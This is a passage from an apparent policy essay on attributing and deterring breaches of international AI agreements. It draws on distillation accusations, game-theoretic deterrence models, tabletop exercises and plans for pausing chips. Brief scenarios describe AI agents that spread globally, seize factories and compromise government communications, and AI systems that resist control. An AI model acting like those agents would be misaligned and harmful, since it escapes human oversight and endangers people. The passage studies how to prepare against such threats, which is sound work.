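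When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. That suggests the customer was well organised but does not identify it. The links to specific Moonshot employees would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic published neither the names nor the data. Someone trying to implicate Moonshot could also have copied those employees' details from their public profiles.

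Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported an operation that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House accused foreign entities based mainly in China, in a memo, of copying American models on an industrial scale.

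In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the company had built an internal platform for copying American models and had used it on Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model. He cited US government information but did not publish it. Users noticed that K3 sometimes called itself Claude, and Greenblatt's statistical analysis found that it did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This fits the accusation, but K3 could also have learned to do this from conversations with Claude that people had posted online.

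*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports two responses to the American accusation. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, said sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on the 15th. Several AI researchers called the accusation political or reckless, and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. The short gap makes it unlikely that K3 was built mainly on Fable, but it does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, or older Claude models before that.

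Moonshot promised to publish K3's parameters, but comparing them with Claude's would not show whether K3 learned from Claude's answers. A model that learns from another's answers has its own parameters, so a test for copied ones should find nothing. A watermark in the answers might work better. Tom Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on watermarked text picks up detectable traces of the watermark. Even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked, their test gave a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Anthropic did not mention a watermark in its February accusation.

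The American agencies' advisory of September 2026 gives more detail about the six Chinese firms it accuses than about the state. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the American models each firm copied, including 18 for Moonshot, Fable among them. The advisory also describes resellers that remove identifying data from requests. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies believe Beijing tacitly encouraged the copying but did not direct it.

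The agencies also suggested that providers secretly give suspected copiers slightly altered answers. The Next Web pointed out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and accused Washington of double standards, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The ministry argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In July, Beijing had accused American developers of training on the output of Chinese models. Part of the ministry's reply addressed whether distillation is wrong, not whether it happened.

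A court could have ordered both sides to produce their records. But American companies preferred lobbying to lawsuits because neither country's law gave them a clear basis for a claim, according to a Chinese intellectual property specialist cited in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Anthropic complained to the Senate about Alibaba and asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers and close loopholes in the chip export rules. Both measures would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic was itself defending lawsuits from music publishers, who say it trained Claude on song lyrics without a licence.

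### Who held the evidence

In all three cases, a private company held most of the evidence, and outsiders saw only what it chose to show them.

| Case | How far the public evidence reached | Who held the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage campaign | Accounts; Anthropic named a state without publishing its reasons | Anthropic, and perhaps the victims and authorities |
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI, and the particular models it was testing | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
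| Copying by query | Accounts, and six companies if the unpublished data are sound; awareness by a state was only "likely" | American developers and US agencies |

The Hugging Face attribution is the most convincing of the three. OpenAI had as much interest in the outcome as Anthropic did in the other two cases, but it was admitting to something that damaged it, and the victim could confirm the details. Other states have more reason to ask for the logs when a company accuses a competitor or a foreign government.

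A verifier may not get a company's customer records, because an AI agreement would give it no automatic right to them and handing them over could expose innocent users and trade secrets. The sealed computing environment that Baker and colleagues propose for training records might also help with this. A verifier could check inside it whether the accounts, payments and addresses led to the accused company, and publish only the answer. The accused would still have to trust that nobody had altered the logs before they went in. OpenAI and Hugging Face could be sure of their result because each had kept its own records before either knew what the other had.

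## Whether penalties deter when the wrong party may be blamed

Before imposing a penalty, a government has to decide how sure it must be that it has identified the violator. A government considering a breach has to guess whether others will punish it, and whether they might do so even if it complies. Economists and political scientists have modeled both decisions mathematically, mostly for cyberattacks, cartels and teams of workers. Nobody has tested these models on an AI agreement.

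### From evidence to a decision

Suppose a model with a forbidden capability appears online under a false name, and only three states, P, Q and R, have developers that could have trained it. Investigators use each state's chips and past conduct to estimate the probability that it is responsible, and arrive at 0.5 for P, 0.3 for Q and 0.2 for R. They then find traces of an unusual training method. They estimate the chance of finding such traces at 0.8 if P is responsible, 0.4 if Q is and 0.2 if R is. These figures are invented.

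The investigators combine the two sets of numbers using Bayes' rule. They multiply each state's earlier probability by the corresponding chance of the evidence, then divide each product by the sum of all three, which is 0.56.

| State | Probability before | Chance of the evidence if guilty | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
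| R | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The probability that P is guilty is 0.71, not the 0.8 in P's row. It also depends on the probabilities the investigators started with. If they had given P 0.2 and R 0.5, the same evidence would have left P at 0.42. Two governments can therefore examine the same evidence and disagree in good faith about who did it.

Whether 0.71 is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, a government should punish when:

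p × gain from punishing the guilty > (1 − p) × cost of punishing the innocent

If the harm from penalizing the wrong party is four times the gain from penalizing the right one, p has to be above 0.8, so the government should wait. Suppose an informant then gives a report that is twice as likely if P is guilty as if Q or R is. That raises the probability that P is guilty to about 0.83, and the government can act. But the report has to be independent of the earlier evidence. If the informant had only heard about the traces in the model, the investigators would be counting the traces twice.

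### What restrains a party

The threshold of 0.8 tells a government what to do about one suspected breach. It leaves out how the decision affects parties that are thinking about the next one. A party that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. What restrains it is how much a breach would add to its risk:

(chance of punishment if guilty − chance if innocent) × penalty > gain from the breach

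Suppose a party would gain 10 from a forbidden training run and the penalty is 40. If the other parties punish it half the time when it is guilty and 10 per cent of the time when it is innocent, a breach adds 0.4 × 40, or 16, to its expected losses. That exceeds 10, so the party complies. If they still punish it half the time when it is guilty, but 30 per cent of the time when it is innocent, a breach adds only 8, so the party goes ahead with the run. The increase in wrongful punishment is enough to remove the deterrent.

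Raising the penalty above 50 would restore deterrence. But an innocent party would then expect to lose more than 15 from being wrongly blamed, and it might prefer to leave the agreement. If a party were equally likely to be blamed whether or not it had committed a breach, no penalty would be large enough to deter it.

When several states decide together, their voting rule affects both the chance of punishing a guilty party and the chance of punishing an innocent one. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models this by combining a voting rule with a signalling game, in which one player draws conclusions from another's visible actions. In a simple invented example, three states judge a case separately, and each votes to punish a guilty party 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent of the time.

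| Votes needed to punish | Chance if guilty | Chance if innocent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 49% | 50 points |
| Two | 90% | 10% | 79 points |
| Three | 51% | 1% | 50 points |

A majority vote deters best here. Unanimity deters no better than letting any one state act alone, though it spares almost every innocent party. The advantage of voting shrinks if the three states are allies or rely on the same intelligence, because they will then make the same mistakes. If the suspect has a veto, as the United States and China would on the MIRI draft's council, the council will almost never punish it, whether or not it is guilty.

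### Hiding behind a more aggressive party

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), written with cyberattacks in mind, is the fullest analysis of deterrence with several suspects. In its model, one defender faces several possible attackers, and at most one of them at a time has an opportunity to attack. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code, which is more likely after some parties' attacks than after others'. It can retaliate against one suspect, several or none. It benefits from hitting the guilty party and is worse off for hitting an innocent one, so it uses a threshold like the 0.8 above.

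The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It may miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts. It may raise a false alarm, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The hackers were working for the party's own Michigan branch, which was simulating a Russian attack. Or it may blame the wrong party. In 1998, the United States attributed intrusions into its military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

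The main result is that one party's aggression makes the others bolder. In the example of P, Q and R, suppose that P commits half of all breaches and the other two a quarter each. Evidence then emerges that is eight times as likely if P is guilty as if Q or R is. The probability that P is guilty is now 0.89, which is above the threshold for punishment, so the other parties punish it. Now suppose that Q starts breaking the rule five times as often. P's share of all breaches falls to a quarter, and the same evidence puts the probability of its guilt at 0.73, below the threshold. P has become safer from punishment without changing its conduct, so it has reason to commit more breaches, which in turn draws suspicion away from Q and R.

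Baliga and colleagues prove that this process settles at a single outcome rather than spiraling until everyone cheats. Suspicion depends on how often each party attacks relative to the others. If all of them double their attacks, each remains at least as suspect as before and faces at least as much retaliation. In crime waves, by contrast, more crime leaves fewer police for each case, so a city can stay at either a high or a low level of crime.

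A defender therefore can't deal with its adversaries one at a time. Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, because a quieter state could then attack freely and let those two take the blame. An AI agreement under which only the United States and China were monitored would have the same weakness. If those two blamed each other for every unexplained training run, a developer in a third country would have little to fear.

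A party can also deliberately shift blame to another. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean network addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In a version of the model where one attacker can imitate others, it prefers to imitate parties that are aggressive and easy to copy. It also prefers those whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is especially convincing. Under a compute agreement, an attacker might therefore imitate the state with the best-documented chips, since investigators would believe forged records from those chips more readily than a forged clue against a secretive state.

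### When better attribution backfires

Baliga and colleagues show that, in their model, some improvements in attribution always strengthen deterrence, while others can weaken it.

| Change | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Detecting more breaches and always identifying the violator correctly | Never weakens it |
| Raising fewer false alarms | Never weakens it |
| Detecting more breaches of every kind, with identification no better or worse | Never weakens it |
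| Missing breaches that investigators would have detected but not pinned on the violator | Never weakens it |
| Detecting more breaches whose violator is hard to identify | Can weaken it |
| Refining evidence that is already strong enough to act on | Can weaken it |

A hypothetical case in which Iran faces cyberattacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia illustrates the danger of detecting hard-to-attribute breaches. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, but none of them look Saudi, so it can safely punish Saudi Arabia for any attack that does. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi.

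An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38 per cent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, and as these become more common, Iran's confidence that Israel is behind an apparently Israeli attack falls from 76 to about 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating after those as well, so Saudi Arabia and Israel both end up attacking whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

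Power sensors could have a similar effect on a compute agreement. If they revealed many more undeclared jobs in data centres shared by dozens of customers, but not whose jobs they were, investigators would have more suspects for every breach, including breaches they could previously have traced. The sensors would have to come with better contract and payment records.

Refining good evidence can also backfire. In another example, the United States is willing to retaliate after an attack from North Korean servers, even though it might be a false alarm. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use and that it can sometimes find after an attack. Finding the code makes it certain, but if the code is missing, it now doubts a case it would once have acted on, since a real North Korean attack might have left the code behind. In equilibrium, the chance that North Korea attacks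 rises from a quarter to a third.

Signed records from secure chips might make other kinds of evidence less convincing. Once governments expected such records behind every serious accusation, they would find a case built on electricity bills and witnesses weak, even if they would have accepted it a few years earlier. A violator could then avoid blame just by using older chips that don't produce them.

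Both examples assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. A secret improvement in detection can't do this kind of harm, because more information always makes retaliation more accurate if the attackers' behaviour stays the same. But states that negotiate a verification system will know a good deal about how it works.

### Committing in advance

A penalty cannot prevent a breach that has already happened, so a government deciding whether to impose one weighs the benefit of punishing the right party against the harm of punishing the wrong one. It ignores the breaches that a stricter policy would have prevented. It would do better to commit to a policy before any breach, for example by publishing a doctrine and disciplining commanders who depart from it. Baliga and colleagues find that when the defender can commit in advance, each attacker attacks either less or the same amount.

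The defender's best commitment is to retaliate more than it otherwise would after some signals, but not all. In one of their examples, a weak signal appears a third of the time whether or not there has been an attack. A strong signal appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time otherwise. Without a commitment, the attacker always attacks, and the defender retaliates half the time after either signal. With a commitment, the defender ignores the weak signal and retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong one. The attacker then holds back when it has little to gain.

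Under the deterrence formula, it makes sense to ignore the weak signal. Retaliating after it would raise the chance of punishment equally for the guilty and the innocent, so it would deter nobody. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates anyway, because it knows that this attacker usually attacks and is therefore confident enough of the attacker's guilt even when the new evidence is worthless. A defender would be similarly tempted to punish a state with a bad reputation.

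Commitment also changes who should face the strongest threats. It is most useful against parties whose attacks are easy to attribute or who would be deterred by a slightly higher risk of punishment, and these may not be the most aggressive parties. Raising the chance of sanctions from 40 to 50 per cent might deter an undecided state, but it will not deter one determined to get a more powerful AI model whatever the consequences.

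Baliga and colleagues are wary of a proposal by the security experts Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who used it, and as deterrence improves, a growing share of apparent attacks will be false alarms. The proposed AI rules for host states are somewhat safer because they would punish a host for its own failure to report, but they could still punish an innocent host that had no way to see the breach.

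The choice of penalty also affects deterrence. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always helps deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it. A defender that is unsure will be tempted to use the milder weapon, even where it would otherwise have used the severe one, and attackers will expect this. The result is a reason for caution about partial penalties, but not a conclusive one, because the model leaves out escalation and the danger of making extreme weapons seem normal.

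*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for policymakers by the same three scholars, recommends acting firmly when the information is good and accepting that a state can't retaliate against every attack. Leaving a breach unanswered may be the right policy when the evidence is poor, although Iklé's followers regard it as a failure of arms control.

### Punishing everyone

Sometimes the parties can tell that a breach has probably happened but cannot identify a suspect. They could then punish everyone. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this in cartels, where firms agree to limit their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the others' output. If the price falls, a member may have cheated, or customers may have bought less.

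In their model, a price below a certain level starts a price war. All the firms produce more for a fixed time, lose profits and then return to the agreement. This threat deters all the firms from cheating, so every price war punishes them for bad luck, and they know this. They still have to carry out the punishment, because cheating would be profitable if they let a low price pass.

Two states could do the same with a limit on training. Suppose neither can inspect the other, but both can see how quickly new models are improving. If progress is suspiciously fast, they suspend the limit for a year, and each loses 40. In this invented example, the chance of a suspicious year is 10 per cent when both comply and 50 per cent when one cheats. A breach then adds 16 to the cheater's expected losses, as in the earlier example, so a state that would gain 10 from a breach complies. But even when both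 comply, each loses an average of 4 a year to mistaken suspensions, and the agreement has to be worth more than that to each of them.

A price war at least benefits customers, whereas a year of unrestricted training could endanger people in every country, including those outside the agreement. A less dangerous group penalty, such as a shared suspension of new chip purchases, would be better.

The parties could also trigger the penalty less often. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) describes a later refinement of the cartel model that supports this approach. Severe punishment after only very bad signals usually works better than milder punishment after a wider range of signals, because moderately bad signals are less reliable for distinguishing cheating from bad luck.

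### Telling one party's breach from another's

The parties can avoid the waste of punishing everyone if different violators leave different evidence. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than it could ensure on its own, provided the public signals are informative enough. In particular, one player's breach must change the probabilities of the signals in a pattern that another player's breach would not produce. No single signal has to identify the violator with certainty.

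In an invented example with two states, P and Q, the verifier each year finds evidence that points to P, evidence that points to Q, or nothing. The state the evidence points to pays the other 40. If both comply, the evidence points to P in 20 per cent of years and to Q in another 20 per cent.

| | Evidence points to P | Evidence points to Q | Effect on P of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 20% | 20% | |
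| P breaks the rule and leaves its own traces | 60% | 20% | Loses 16 |
| P breaks the rule and leaves traces that fit both | 40% | 40% | Loses nothing |

Honest states each expect to pay 8 a year and receive 8, so the system costs them nothing on average. If P breaches and leaves its own traces, its expected payments rise by 16 and its receipts stay the same, so a gain of 10 is not worth it. If P's traces fit both states equally well, its expected payments and receipts each rise by 8 and cancel out. Doubling the fine would double both increases, so they would still cancel out. The parties would then have to use a penalty that hurts them all, even though the verifier finds evidence equally often in both cases.

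This suggests that parties to an AI agreement should try to make their traces different. Registers with separate entries for each state, chips that sign records with separate keys, and a ban on mixing several states' jobs in one data centre would help. None of these measures has to be perfect, as long as one party's breach doesn't look the same as another's.

### Group penalties and free riding

Group penalties can also encourage parties to take precautions that nobody else can see. Bengt Holmström studied the underlying problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes it as how to pay team members who can observe only the team's total output, not one another's effort.

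Suppose each of ten states could spend 10 on supervising its own developers, and each state's spending would be worth 30 to the group, or 3 to each member. The group would gain 20, but the state that paid would lose 7, so no state spends the money. Holmström proved that, in general, no way of sharing the whole output among the members can solve this problem, because a member that spends more bears the full cost and gets only part of the result.

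A group penalty removes the incentive to skimp on supervision by taking something from the members. If each state deposited 20 and all ten lost their deposits whenever the total fell short, a state that skimped on supervision would save 10 and lose 23. The money has to go to somebody outside the group, because a member that received it would have reason to want the others to fail.

Holmström's result assumes that the members don't mind risk. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen 1987) shows that a "massacre" contract can also deter members who do. When the result is bad, it punishes everyone except one member chosen at random, so the money can stay in the team. States seem unlikely to agree to a lottery in which one of them profits from a breach.

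### Two large parties or many

Attribution is simpler when an agreement has only two parties, because each knows whether it ordered a breach itself. In an agreement between the United States and China, if the United States was sure that one of the two governments had ordered a breach, and it had not done so itself, it would know that China had. It could still be unsure whether a breach had occurred, whether somebody outside the agreement was responsible, or whether one of its own companies had acted without its knowledge. Two large parties should therefore put most of their effort into detecting breaches and avoiding false alarms. If the two governments blamed each other, other countries would still not know which was responsible.

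Punishing everyone can also work between two parties, because each has a large effect on the outcome, but that changes as the number of parties grows. Suppose even a party that tries to comply has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, perhaps because one of its companies ignores the rules. After any breach, all parties lose 40.

| Parties | Chance of a group penalty if all try to comply | What a deliberate breach adds to the violator's expected losses |
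|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 36 |
| 10 | 40% | 24 |
| 30 | 79% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.2 |

With 30 parties, a deliberate breach that gains the violator 10 is already worthwhile, because another party will probably trigger the penalty anyway. Tolerating more breaches before punishing doesn't solve the problem. If 100 parties waited until six of them had broken the rule, a deliberate breach would add 6.8 to the violator's expected losses. That is the most any such cut-off can add, and it is still less than the gain of 10. The parties would also punish one another in 38 per cent of years.

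Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove a general version of this. When chance independently affects each member's conduct, collective penalties can sustain cooperation only if the members are extraordinarily patient, and the patience they need grows exponentially with the size of the group. As in the table, the reason is that a single member's conduct hardly ever decides whether the group is punished.

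Large groups do cooperate, but they usually monitor members separately and punish the ones who cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of Quebec's maple syrup producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members. The cartel monitors each member's sales. Members comply because it can search the premises of those who break its rules, impound their syrup and eventually seize their farms, not because they fear that the whole cartel will collapse.

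Random audits are close to the best possible form of monitoring in their analysis. Suppose an auditor has a 40 per cent chance of examining each party every year, always finds a breach and never accuses an innocent party. With a penalty of 40, a breach adds 16 to the violator's expected losses whether there are three parties or three hundred, but auditing three hundred takes a hundred times as much work. The amount of information has to grow roughly in proportion to the membership, so a worldwide compute agreement would need the register of chips far more than an agreement between two states.

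Different rules may also call for different kinds of enforcement. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky compare a large community, where people who have never met punish one another's cheating, with two partners who deal only with each other. As monitoring gets worse or cheating becomes more profitable, the community's results deteriorate faster than the pair's. On that basis, many states might together be able to enforce a duty to report accidents, while a cap on the largest training runs would depend more on the penalties the United States and China could impose on each other.

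### Where the models fit AI badly

The firms in Green and Porter's model repeatedly choose how much to produce, and the threat of losing future profits deters them from cheating. An AI agreement may not last long enough for such a threat to work. Suppose the agreement is worth 10 a year to a state, and a breach would raise the chance of losing it for good by 0.4. If the state thinks the agreement has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year without a breach, the coming years are worth 90 and the expected loss from a breach is 36. If it puts that chance at 50 per cent, the coming years are worth only 10 and the expected loss is 4. A state that expects superintelligence within a few years will be closer to the second case, and a violator that expected to dominate its rivals afterwards might not fear their penalties at all.

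The models also assume that a defender can survive a breach. In Baliga and colleagues' model, deterrence means fewer attacks, and in several of their examples the most determined attackers still attack whenever they can. That is tolerable for most hacking, but it would not be if one forbidden training run could produce a system that nobody could control. Governments need a way to stop such a run, and a high probability of punishing the violator afterwards is a poor substitute.

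The parties are also unsure how often investigators name the wrong state, because there may be only one or two serious accusations in a decade. By contrast, a verifier that checks 1,000 data centres a month can learn how often its instruments raise false alarms. All the calculations above assume that both the accuser and the potential violator know these error rates. A potential violator that believes investigators are incompetent won't be deterred by their actual skill.

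In most of the models, whoever decides to break the rule also suffers the penalty. But a developer might gain from a forbidden training run while its home state was punished. The penalty would then deter the breach only if it led the government to supervise its companies, and it would have no direct effect on an AI agent that exceeded the limit without orders. Punishing a state for such an accident is closer to Holmström's problem of hidden effort than to deterring an attack.

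Baliga and colleagues also treat attackers and defender as separate parties, whereas the United States and China would each be both. They point out that a party wrongly hit in retaliation might strike back, and the conflict could spread. But if that party couldn't tell who had hit it, it might do nothing, so poor attribution could sometimes contain a conflict. They leave this question for future research.

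Violators outside the agreement are also hard to deter, because they have no membership benefits to lose. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, study large groups in which some players never cooperate, whatever the others do. Even when the group can reward and punish individuals, cooperation collapses if these players can secure more than the average member gets, because the others then do better by copying them. The group must be able to make defectors worse off than everyone else without doing similar damage to its own members.

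In a compute agreement, the players who never cooperate could be states that refuse to sign, or developers that move to those states. The MIRI draft's restrictions on selling them AI chips should leave most of them worse off. But if a state with its own chip factories prospered outside the agreement, members would start to question whether to stay.

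## Planning a response before the violator is known

Penalties come after a breach, but governments may have to halt a forbidden training run or contain an attack by AI agents while they are still arguing about who is responsible. Some planners think governments could decide much of that response in advance, because many useful actions are the same whoever committed the breach.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI crises in general. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and harm and prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha and colleagues would instead collect many different scenarios and look for government abilities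 that help in most of them. In their pilot, the abilities to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities.

Those abilities seldom ended a crisis by themselves. By the researchers' count, mobilising institutions could stop the chain of events in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use could do so in 32 per cent. They rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on their list, with at most two ratings each, so the figures are illustrative. Still, they suggest that it may be easier to agree in advance on how to organise a response than on how to stop the danger.

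### What players chose in the exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which RAND tried out such decisions. RAND ran the exercise, designed for 10 to 16 players, four times from spring 2025. Counting each session separately, 17 current or former American officials and 33 analysts took part. They played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

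In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The organisers did not reveal who was behind it. Players in every session discussed the likely culprit, because their preferred responses depended on it:

- If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
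- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that ideally included China.
- If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

Players wanted faster attribution because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while also asking for its help with network security. They also looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

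In every session, players questioned whether the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action.

The second turn took place a week later. Investigators had established that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. Players in all four sessions now called for international cooperation, including with China, and wished that a back channel to Beijing already existed. They also wanted to attack the agents, by means ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one session,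 players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that governments would need to coordinate these responses.

A government that had spent the first week preparing to fight China would have been badly placed to ask for its cooperation in the second week. But the organisers chose the culprit, and if the second turn had revealed a Chinese attack, an early offer to cooperate might have looked naive. Smith and colleagues also report themes from the discussions rather than votes, and they adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions. The exercises show that experienced people wanted a plan for an unknown attacker, but they don't show that such a plan would work.

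*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later series of ten exercises about a biological threat, with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody had accidentally released a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The paper's summary does not list attribution as a key issue, but it does list the choice between restricting AI models and concentrating on particular threat actors. A government can restrict a model without knowing who misused it, but it has to identify a threat actor to pursue one. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help regardless of who had made the virus.

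*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more exercises, which RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, organised in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials knew who had developed the model, but their government had funded the company and had to rely on its account of the risks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

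Attribution was not among the six issues that dominated these discussions either. The officials struggled to decide whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and spent time debating this that they could have spent responding. They wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for escalation, have their own experts who could evaluate models, and set up international arrangements that could start quickly. A plan therefore has to specify each action and when it begins.

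### Acting on an ambiguous finding

The verifier of a compute agreement would often have evidence that something was wrong without being sure of a breach. A power meter might show unexplained activity, or a whistleblower might have heard only part of a conversation. Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly forceful responses, each of which would place some burden on an innocent party.

In a **request for clarification**, the verifier asks for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from all parties, as some arms control treaties provide. An innocent operator loses some staff time and may have to reveal a little about a legitimate project.

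In a **focused investigation**, the verifier checks the suspicious site, company or group of employees more intensively than it could check everyone. It might sample more computing jobs, interview more people or assign more analysts. The IAEA does something similar when it repeats the full inventory of a nuclear facility, which is slow and expensive. An innocent operator has to put up with the disruption, but the prospect of an investigation gives every operator a reason to keep good records.

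Checks could become more intrusive. Tests that normally produce only a "yes" or "no" could produce more detail, and people could start to read the operator's declarations directly, beginning with the operator's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier's inspectors could read the operator's code. Even a few kilobytes of output might disclose a valuable algorithm, and an innocent company could not take back a secret once a competitor's government had seen it.

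**Precautionary pause.** In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that a party switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. At $2 an hour per H100, a figure Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, pausing 10,000 of them costs $480,000 a day, or $6.7 million over two weeks, and the operator may also lose customers. The pause gives assurance only about declared chips, because a hidden data centre would keep running.

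**Partial penalty.** The parties could respond to an ambiguous finding by imposing part of the penalty, or by imposing all of it with some probability. This is meant to deter a party from splitting one large breach into a series of ambiguous small ones. If each ambiguous finding brought a tenth of the full penalty, ten findings would bring the same total penalty as one proven breach. An honest party with faulty meters could receive the same total.

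An agreement could let the suspect choose whether to pause or be inspected first, as long as the pause would also stop the suspected breach. A secretive company might prefer to stop its chips for a week rather than open its code to inspectors, because the parties could compensate it for a mistaken pause but not for a lost secret.

### Pauses that start and end quickly

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes two ways to contain AI systems that nobody controls. The first is a circuit-breaker, which starts automatically and is easy to reset, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. It suits accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. The second is for an AI system that actively resists control. Officials would authorise increasingly severe measures, from isolating particular systems to cutting off power.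 They would have to work out which kind of incident they were facing, but they would not need to know who had caused it.

American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent, without waiting to find out who sold or why. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce similar circuit-breakers for AI now with fairly little political difficulty, and wants responses that work even when detection and verification are poor. But if governments cut off power in a widespread shutdown, they could endanger people who depend on medical equipment, so he also recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and electricity.

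The technical means of pausing chips are less ready. Inspectors could disconnect the chips by hand at declared sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring chips to have a licence that an international body could revoke, or to deactivate themselves after a set total number of operations. Anyone who took control of such a system could stop a rival's economy as well as a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of verification equipment for enforcement.

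The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has two provisions that could serve as models. Its technical body could pause an approved training run, or a whole class of them, if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. In an emergency, the head of that body could also immediately tighten the limits on training and unmonitored chips, but these changes would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved them. An automatic expiry date matters even more for a pause, because without one the party that benefits from its rival's idle chips could keep asking for more time.

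### A plan sorted by what investigators know

A plan for a compute agreement could combine these proposals by dividing actions into those that can be taken before a violator is identified, those that require a location and those that require a named violator. No government has adopted the plan below. Its confidence levels and most of its deadlines are invented, but the 24-hour deadline for admitting inspectors comes from the MIRI draft.

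| Action | Trigger | Confidence | Deadline | Who decides | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No culprit required** | | | | | |
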